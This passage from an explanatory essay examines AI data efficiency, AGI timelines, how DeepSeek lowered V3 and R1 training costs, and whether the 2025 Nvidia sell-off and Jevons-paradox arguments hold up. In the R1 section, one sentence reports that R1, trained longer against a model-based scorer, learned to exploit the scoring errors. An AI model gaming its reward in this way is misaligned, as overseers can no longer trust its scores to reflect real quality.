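Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, emphasizes that current methods are far less efficient than the brain. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, a difference Patel calls close to a millionfold. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million at 200 trillion. Later training is just as wasteful. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may generate hundreds or thousands of attempts.

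Patel argues that evolution could not have done the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes (750 megabytes by Cotra's more compact count), while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution could have passed on a good learning method, but not a trained network. Counting sights and sounds, people take in perhaps tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people take in much less and are just as intelligent.

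A third objection is that larger models learn more from each token, so better hardware might close the gap. Patel answers with the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which has the same form as the equation Ho and colleagues started from. One term of the loss (A/N^α) shrinks as parameters increase, and another (B/D^β) shrinks as data increases.

When a developer divides compute well between parameters and data, the two terms are of similar size. With the Chinchilla constants (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would eliminate the parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without any increase in the loss. The data could then shrink by a factor of

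1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. Under this law, no number of chips can make up a shortfall of thousands or more, so matching human data efficiency would take a different learning method.

A more data-efficient method wouldn't necessarily need less compute. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, 78,000 times the 200 million words a person takes in, but used only 40 times the lifetime anchor's compute. On Cotra's figures, the brain performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each of those words, some 2,000 times what Llama's training used per token. Much of the brain's computation is for seeing and moving, so the comparison is rough. But an algorithm that learned more from each word might do so by calculating more, and would then benefit from fast chips.

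The strongest reply to Patel is that the gap may not matter, and he offers much of this argument himself. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford very inefficient training. Data for common office tasks is easy to collect. AI companies also plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the data problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of computer science, with a machine-checked proof in October 2026. Data-hungry methods can therefore produce original work in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. Jobs that constantly present new problems and give slow or ambiguous feedback are a harder test.

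### Is scale enough?

The anchors also assume that developers can reach AGI by adding effective compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected this when Cotra's report came out. As Alexander recounts, Yudkowsky expected a change of approach that no efficiency factor could capture, much as nobody could build an aeroplane at any reasonable price in 1900, but people could by 1920. The abilities that current systems lack, such as continual learning, may also require such a change.

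Cotra answered in 2020 that a model might simply need to be larger to gain a missing ability. Her framework implied that the models of the time should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, so she wasn't surprised that they learned new skills slowly. Alexander adds that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred by 2026, and that progress has stayed measurable. The one break he sees since 2020 is the arrival in 2024 of models that use extra compute to reason before answering.

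That break weakens the claim that scale alone produced the recent progress. Developers changed their methods and data as they added compute, and nobody has tested the methods of 2020 at today's scale. The record supports the narrower claim that steady changes of method, combined with growing compute, have been enough to sustain progress so far. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky had also expected AGI before the 2050s, because researchers would look for a new paradigm if the current one was going to take that long.

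### The dates in late 2026

The leaders of Google DeepMind now expect AGI much sooner than Cotra did. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects it within two to three years, according to the *Free Press Journal* article *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

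In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of reaching "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. It doesn't have to match exceptional people.

Neither forecast is based on the biological anchors, but both can be compared with them. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would rise only about tenfold between December 2026 and Legg's date, and 100 to 1,000 times by Hassabis's. In the table's middle column, Legg's date comes just before effective compute reaches the short-horizon anchor, and Hassabis's range comes before it reaches the medium-horizon one. So both forecasts fit Cotra's framework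 only if AGI needs less compute than her most heavily weighted anchor, or if efficiency is rising faster than threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, allows that the current paradigm could reach its limits by the end of the decade and that human-level AGI could take longer than a few years.

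## December 2024 to January 2025: how DeepSeek cut training costs

The efficiency gains in these forecasts are averages over many models, and companies rarely explain how they made their models more efficient. DeepSeek is an exception. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model, and described its design and training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

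DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that complied with American export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the H800 is slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for AI, and that its links to neighbouring chips carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The two chips are otherwise similar, so V3 is evidence of what a developer can do with slow links between fast chips, but little evidence of what one can do with slow chips.

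### Fewer calculations: mixture-of-experts

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, rather than all of them as in an ordinary "dense" model.

All but three of V3's 61 layers contain 257 small networks called experts. One of them processes every token. The layer calculates how well each token matches the other 256, sends it to the eight best matches, and adds up their outputs, giving better matches more weight. The model learns this matching during training. Apart from the eight chosen experts in each of these layers, the 37 billion parameters used to process a token are the same for every token.

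For 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's training compute is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, training V3 would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much. Zhao and colleagues count more of the computation and get 250 billion FLOP per token, rather than 222 billion, for texts of 4,096 tokens. Their figure raises V3's total to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

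The design fails if most tokens go to a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a handicap that affects only which experts a token goes to. After every training step, the software raises the handicap of overloaded experts and lowers that of underused ones. Compared with the penalty, this method raised a 229-billion-parameter model's score on a set of programming problems from 40.2 to 46.3 percent, but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by about a point.

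Mixture-of-experts predates DeepSeek. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the technique's use in language systems to Google's GShard in 2020 and the Mixtral model of January 2024.

The design reduces computation but uses a lot of memory. The model might use any expert for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text with V3 at scale is 320 chips. For a single user, however, Zhao and colleagues report that V3 can run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000.

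### Less memory: compressed attention

A language model uses an operation called attention to relate each new token it writes to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores for each earlier token a "key" (used to judge whether the token is relevant) and a "value" (the information to take from it). The stored data grows with the length of the text.

V3 has 128 attention heads, which each look for different relationships. If each head stored its own key and value of 128 numbers, every token would need 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer. V3's multi-head latent attention stores a single compressed list of 512 numbers, from which all the heads can work, plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position. At two bytes per number, the total is

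(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values that its attention heads store for each token, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes of memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 66 gigabytes for a text of that length, or 516 kilobytes per token, even though its heads already share keys and values in groups. The compression also saves time, because a chip generating one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. These savings come mostly when people use the model, so they explain little of V3's low training cost.

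### Less time: 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping communication

Developers usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. For most of V3's large multiplications, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers, which take up half the space. In theory, this doubles the speed of those multiplications without changing the number of operations.

An 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values. If one extreme number sets the scale for a large table, the ordinary numbers round to zero or close to it. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an extreme number would affect the rounding only in its own group. Each group held 128 numbers for the model's intermediate results and a block of 128 by 128 for its parameters.

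The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a trial with sums of 4,096 terms, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2 percent. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's software moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. The most sensitive parts of the model stay in 16 or 32 bits.

DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both 8-bit and 16-bit precision, on about a trillion tokens, and the 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a 0.25 percent rise in loss is equivalent to losing about 5 percent of the compute, which is small compared with a speed-up of anything near twofold. But the older A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format, so this part of V3's saving came from a newer chip as well as from better software.

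DeepSeek also saved time by having chips communicate and calculate at once. V3's experts are spread across many chips, and every token has to travel to its experts and back. On the H800s this took about as long as the calculation, so overlapping the two perfectly would halve the total time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds data into the neural network from both ends, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another.

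The overlap requires each chip to reserve 20 of its 132 processing units for communication and to keep two copies of its share of the parameters. DeepSeek also designed the model to suit the hardware, limiting each token to experts on at most four servers because links between servers are about a third as fast as links within one.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. When V3 generates text, its prediction for the second token is accepted 85 to 90 percent of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

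| Technique | Calculation | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 18 times less than using all parameters | No saving: every expert stays in memory | Less calculation, more communication |
| Compressed attention | Little change | 70 KB per token of text | Faster writing |
| 8-bit arithmetic | No change | Half, where used | Up to twice the speed |
| Overlapping communication | No change | Slightly more | Up to half, if perfect |
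| Predicting two tokens | Slightly more | Slightly more | Writing 1.8 times as fast |

DeepSeek's engineers would have preferred better hardware. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, they call their fix for imprecise addition "merely a compromise" and ask chipmakers for more precise 8-bit addition and separate hardware to handle communication. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network between DeepSeek's servers limits V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user. With the much faster links of Nvidia's GB200 system, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical limits, and real systems are slower, but they show that the same model can run much faster on better hardware.

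### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching V3 to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the later stages that turn it into an assistant. It then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The chip-hours are plausible. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the pretraining chip-hours gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about 35 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is well within the normal range for training language models. Pretraining would take 54 days on 2,048 chips.

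The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Since the figure is chip-hours times a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, though DeepSeek doesn't list these. DeepSeek reports that it never had to repeat part of the final run, but it doesn't say whether any earlier runs failed. Any that did would add to the cost.

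V3's reported training cost also doesn't include the cost of making an early internal version of R1, which DeepSeek used to write some of V3's later training examples. When DeepSeek trained an older model on such examples, that model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent, and its answers became about twice as long.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it left out research and experiments. This criticism is fair when people treat the figure as the cost of building a company like DeepSeek, but it is weaker when they compare one final training run with another, because the usual figures for training compute also exclude research and experiments.

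Estimates of DeepSeek's total hardware are much vaguer. McKay reports in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”* that Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, claimed DeepSeek had tens of thousands of high-end chips. That could mean 20,000 or 90,000, and Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Zhao and colleagues write that regulations limited the V3 cluster to just over 2,000 chips, although its network design could connect 16,384. Both can be true, since a company may own several clusters.

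The uncertainty about how many chips DeepSeek had matters because more chips would have allowed more research leading up to V3. A company with 20,000 chips has 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run would have used 1.6 percent of them. With only the 2,048 chips of the V3 cluster, the share would be about 16 percent. Renting even that cluster for a year would cost $36 million at DeepSeek's assumed price.

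### Against Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model is the closest comparison because Meta also published the model's design and training compute, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The scores below are for both models before they were trained as assistants. DeepSeek tested both models itself, under the same conditions.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2024 |
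| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Error in predicting varied text (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 52.8% | 64.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 49.0% | 61.6% |

V3 used 11.6 times less compute, almost entirely because its mixture-of-experts design gave it 11 times fewer active parameters. It was trained on only 5 percent fewer tokens. The other techniques made this design practical on DeepSeek's chips and sped up the calculations.

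At V3's speed per chip, a training run the size of Llama's would take about 31 million chip-hours and cost $62 million at $2 an hour.

V3 is slightly worse than Llama at predicting text. According to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, V3 would need about 25 percent more compute to match Llama, which would reduce the saving to about ninefold. V3 beats Llama on exams by much more than their similar text prediction would suggest, and better data may be part of the reason. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, though mathematics, reasoning and code also made up 42 percent of Llama's.

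Llama is an easy baseline for V3 to beat, however. Meta knew about mixture-of-experts but chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable. Alibaba trained another dense model, Qwen2.5 72B, on 18 trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only 2.4 times as much compute as V3 used, and V3 scored higher on most tests (for example, 64.4 percent against 58.3 percent on MMLU-Pro).

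### R1: learning from answers a program can check

R1 began as an experiment called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek took V3 as it stood after pretraining and trained it by reinforcement learning, without worked solutions. Software could check the answers to the training questions, such as math problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not, plus a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The software then compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of its group:

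advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 are correct. The average correctness score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

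DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization. The usual alternative trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will do. Using the group average instead saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's tests on a small model, the older method came close to matching it only after careful tuning.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts, accuracy reached 86.7 percent. The model's answers also grew longer during training, so part of the improvement came from using more compute for each question.

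R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which were reasoning problems, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered everyday requests. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the mathematics test, according to Nature Asia. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* described the model's reasoning performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1.

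DeepSeek published R1's training cost only in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 chip-hours, creating the training examples took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, these 147,000 chip-hours cost $294,000, excluding preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s. That is about 5 percent of V3's cost, and adding the two gives a total of $5.87 million.

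R1 was built on V3, so its $294,000 training cost does not show that a reasoning model can be trained from scratch for that amount. The method can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces some of the time, and DeepSeek says that pretraining on large amounts of mathematics and code enabled V3 to make plausible attempts. The method also works best where software can check the result. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. For everyday requests, DeepSeek used another model to score the answers, but only in the last 400 steps, because with longer training R1 learned to exploit scoring errors.

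### Help from other companies' models

Some of V3's ability may have come from models that cost much more to train. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek states that V3's pretraining data consisted only of web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add AI-generated text. But it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have gained knowledge from them indirectly.

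This is DeepSeek's own account, which outsiders can't check without the pretraining data. It also doesn't show how much the answers helped. Any developer that trains on recent web pages gets some of the same benefit. But if the help was large, V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP understates the compute behind its abilities, because some of that compute was OpenAI's. A developer at the frontier can't get this help, because there is no stronger model whose answers it could learn from.

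DeepSeek also openly distilled R1 into six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by training them on R1's 800,000 examples. These models gained reasoning ability without reinforcement learning of their own, but only because R1 already existed.

### Did the saving break the trend?

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's low training cost fit the existing trend. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes his calculation. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute. Combining the two factors, he called a training cost about eight times lower than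 Sonnet's "totally normal".

Amodei's fourfold rate is in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate for a fixed AI workload. The timing also fits, since BGR quotes him as saying that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier.

The factor of two is the weak point in Amodei's argument. He gave Sonnet's training cost only as "a few $10M's". With the factor included, V3 is on the trend if Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million. Without it, that limit falls to $22 million, and V3 was probably ahead of the trend. Amodei had an interest in the answer, and DeepSeek's tests of the finished assistants support him only in part. Sonnet scored higher on graduate-level science questions (65.0 percent against 59.1) and on repairing real software (50.8 against 42.0). V3 scored much higher on the AIME, a mathematics competition (39.2 against 16.0), though it had been trained on R1's solutions.

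Amodei also compared V3 with an earlier fall in prices. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost users a tenth as much as the original GPT-4, and concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". This comparison is weaker evidence because prices also depend on profit margins and the cost of running a model, not just the cost of training it.

DeepSeek's 11.6-fold efficiency gain over Llama mainly shows how much efficiency Meta had given up for the sake of stability. At threefold a year, efficiency should have risen only 1.6-fold in the five months between the two releases, and an 11.6-fold gain should have taken more than two years. But most of the gain came from mixture-of-experts, which was already years old, so it can't measure how fast methods improved in those five months.

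V3 was probably on the efficiency trend or somewhat ahead of it. Epoch AI's range for the yearly efficiency gain is too wide to say more, since almost any plausible result for V3 would fall within it. V3 was also larger than V2, with computation per token up from 155 to 250 billion FLOP, and DeepSeek credited the improvement to greater scale as well as to better design and data. Amodei thought the real novelty was that the company following the cost curve was Chinese, and that this was why technology shares fell that January.

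## January 2025: does cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 percent. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, reported for Reuters that the company lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for Wall Street. The Edge Singapore reported $589 billion. The previous record, a loss of about $279 billion, was also Nvidia's.

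Shares in companies that supply data centres with equipment and electricity fell even further. The table combines figures from Carew and colleagues, Good (2025) at S&P Global and Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout*.

| Company | Business | Fall on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre equipment | 29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | 28.3% |
| NuScale | Nuclear reactors | 27.5% |
| GE Vernova | Turbines | 21.5% |
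| Constellation | Electricity | 20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | 19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | 17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 17.0% |
| Oracle | Software and cloud services | 13.8% |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | 7.0% |

Investors seem to have feared that the world would need less computing overall. They also sold shares in power companies, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only expected rivals to take Nvidia's customers. Microsoft, which buys huge numbers of chips, fell only 2.1 percent, and 351 companies in the S&P 500 rose, according to the Milwaukee Independent.

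Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that the news, if true, could mean less demand for chips, fewer new power plants and less need for large data centres.

### The case for fewer chips

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If other developers can do the same, they need a tenth of the chips for the same job, and their planned purchases are far too large. President Trump had just announced Stargate, a private project to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Three days before the sell-off, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would invest up to $65 billion that year (Choe, 2025, *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*).

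Chipmakers are especially exposed to efficiency gains because their customers already own a lot of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and expects next year's work to take 400,000, so it plans to buy 300,000. If a new method halves the number needed, the company buys only 100,000, and the chipmaker loses two thirds of the order. If the method cuts the number to a tenth, the company needs only 40,000 chips and buys none.

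The newest chips could also lose their price premium. Buyers pay extra for them partly because huge training runs need fast chips with fast links. If a few thousand older chips are enough, buyers no longer have that reason to pay extra, and companies with spare chips can rent them out to compete with new ones.

Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger with a background in computer science and investment analysis, published a 12,000-word case against Nvidia's shares on 24 January. *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) summarises the advantages that Emanuel thought protected the company, including its CUDA programming software and its fast links between chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips with deliberately slowed links, so its success cast doubt on how much buyers should pay for fast links. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*,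 well-known investors shared the essay with millions of followers, though nobody can tell how much of the selling it caused.

This argument could justify a lower share price even if Nvidia's sales kept growing. The shares had risen about 239 percent in 2023 and 171 percent in 2024, to 56 times the company's earnings. Investors paying that price expected years of rapid growth, so slower growth would have disappointed them.

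### Coal in 1865, chips in 2025

The bearish argument assumes that the amount of work stays roughly constant when the work becomes cheaper. The English economist William Stanley Jevons challenged a similar assumption in *The Coal Question* (1865). Many people in Britain worried about running out of coal, and optimists answered that better steam engines would reduce coal use. Jevons replied that "the very contrary is the truth" (quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, 2025).

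Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* explains the reasoning. A more efficient engine makes each turn of a wheel cheaper, so factories find more uses for turning wheels and install more engines. The extra engines use up at least part of the coal saved, which economists call the rebound effect. If the rebound is large enough to raise total coal use, it is called the Jevons paradox.

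Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella applied the idea to AI on the day of the sell-off. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*).

Nadella had an interest in persuading people of this. Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure, and Digitopoly points out that investors were starting to doubt its value. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) reports that Nvidia made a similar case, saying that reasoning models like R1 need "significant numbers" of its chips. Companies that sell chips or cloud services can be right about demand, but their confidence is weak evidence because they would have good reason to express it even if they were wrong.

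### How much demand has to grow

Whether total chip use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. At an elasticity of 1.5, for example, a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 1.5 percent. Suppose that the compute needed for a task falls by a factor g, and the price falls just as much. Use then rises by a factor of g^ε, but each use takes only 1/g as many chips, so the number of chips in use changes by

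g^ε × 1/g = g^(ε−1)

For a tenfold efficiency gain (g = 10), this gives:

| Elasticity ε | Use of AI | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as much | The same number |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as many |

Chip demand therefore rises only if the elasticity exceeds 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold efficiency gain makes people use AI about three times as much, but chip demand still falls by about two thirds. So the claim that "use will skyrocket" doesn't answer the bearish argument unless use rises more than tenfold.

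The formula also assumes that compute is the whole cost of using AI. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which considers companies that use AI to evaluate work, argues that the relevant cost is the total for a usable evaluation, including integrating the system and reviewing its output. Suppose that compute makes up half the cost of a task. A tenfold efficiency gain then lowers the total cost only from 1 to 0.55. At an elasticity of 1.5, use rises about 2.5-fold, so the number of chips needed falls to about a quarter. The elasticity would have to be nearly 4 to keep that number constant.

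Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* agrees with Nadella's conclusion but rejects his analogy to energy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total energy use, and better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. More efficient use of water, however, has often led people to consume more of it.

### Spending the savings on a stronger model

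When AI of a given quality gets cheaper, people buy more of it. Developers can also use an efficiency gain to train a better model. That could keep chip use up even if people had little use for more of today's AI.

Amodei made this argument in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. On his illustrative scaling curve, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods shift the curve, so each result costs less. AI companies regularly find improvements that cut this cost by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10.

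After a tenfold improvement, a developer that was about to spend $100 million could get the planned 60 percent for $10 million and save the other $90 million. If the curve continues, it could instead spend the full $100 million and get 80 percent. Amodei thinks that companies nearly always choose the better model, because more intelligent systems are so valuable, and that they end up spending more on training, limited only by their financial resources. He called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling" and expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to take at least millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.

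His curve shows why companies might not cut their spending, but it doesn't by itself show why they would raise it. On a curve like this, performance rises with the logarithm of spending. If C is spending, g the efficiency gain and a and b constants, then

performance = a + b × ln(gC)

An extra dollar adds b/C to performance, whatever the value of g. The efficiency gain therefore gives the developer a better model for the same money but doesn't change how much the next dollar improves performance. A developer weighing cost against benefit should spend more only if further improvement is worth more at the new, higher level, and should spend less if it is worth less because the model is already good enough for most customers.

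Competition strengthens Amodei's case. A developer that keeps the savings may fall behind a rival that uses the same method to train a better model. But the essay contains no measurements of how companies respond to efficiency gains, and Amodei was not neutral, since his company raises money to train ever larger models.

Epoch AI notes that developers can use V3's main innovations, such as compressed attention and better balancing between experts, in the largest training runs, which makes those runs more attractive. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps others catch up. Epoch AI also notes that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold in the deep-learning era, while algorithms improved rapidly.

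That record refutes the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending on chips. It doesn't show that better algorithms increase spending, because excitement about AI could have increased funding for both research and chips. Growing chip sales after January 2025 are ambiguous for the same reason. The formula compares actual chip use with what it would have been without the efficiency gain, which nobody can observe.

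### When the market is full

Elasticity can also fall as a market matures. Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As computing got cheaper, spending on computers grew from a negligible share of American GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. The share then declined, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market may have become saturated, much as a second mobile phone adds little because a person can only use one at a time.

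The same could happen to AI. Epoch AI accepts that the bearish view would be right if progress stalled at the level of chatbots, because further efficiency gains would mostly make chatbots cheaper to run. Its case for rising spending depends on AI learning to do most kinds of human work, since employers could then spend on AI what they now spend on wages. Labour's share of American GDP is about 60 percent, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6 percent, so there would be room for a hundredfold increase.

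*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because more compute keeps improving their answers. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with phones, but a better answer also has to be worth its price. *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (Michigan Public, July 2026) reported that companies including Uber and Amazon were restricting AI use to reduce their soaring bills. Budgets can therefore limit demand well before people run out of uses. The cutbacks are also consistent with customers being very sensitive to price, in which case lower prices would bring back some of the lost use.

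### Measuring the elasticity

In January 2025 there was little data on how customers respond to AI prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) later estimated this response using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. Several companies often run the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare how many tokens each company sold.

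A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55, but better models tend to cost more, which hides part of customers' response to price. Comparing only companies running the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The most careful version, which also allowed for lasting differences between companies and daily changes in each model's popularity, gave 1.11. Its standard error of 0.22 means values from about 0.7 to 1.5 fit the data. Across that range, the effect of a tenfold efficiency gain runs from halving chip use to more than tripling it.

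Even 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole. When one company cuts its price, much of its new business comes from competitors running the same model, and this switching adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper companies automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely across the whole market.

Lisk (2026) also used OpenRouter data and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed size of the potential market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, describes overall demand as inelastic but reports some evidence that very cheap, fast models led people to use more tokens in total.

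Use appeared to respond much more strongly to price cuts in summer 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that discounts of up to 60 percent on one OpenAI model and 90 percent on another raised their daily use 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold, which implies elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But both models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began, so their use was probably growing anyway. Their combined daily use rose by another 38 percent after the promotion ended and their prices doubled. Much of the increase also replaced use of other models. OpenRouter charges a percentage of what customers spend, so it too benefits from the idea that lower prices bring more business.

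These estimates suggest that cheaper access to existing models would, by itself, leave chip demand flat or somewhat lower in the short run. They are a weaker guide to the long run, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, because firms take time to decide whether and how to use AI. A new kind of product can also raise demand far more than a price cut on an existing one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, and attributes the growth to AI agents, which work through many rounds of reasoning and checking.

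The prices customers paid also fit Amodei's account better than Nadella's. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. Customers were moving to better models rather than just buying more of the old ones at lower prices. But in December 2025, at least 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter still came from models well below the highest available level of intelligence.

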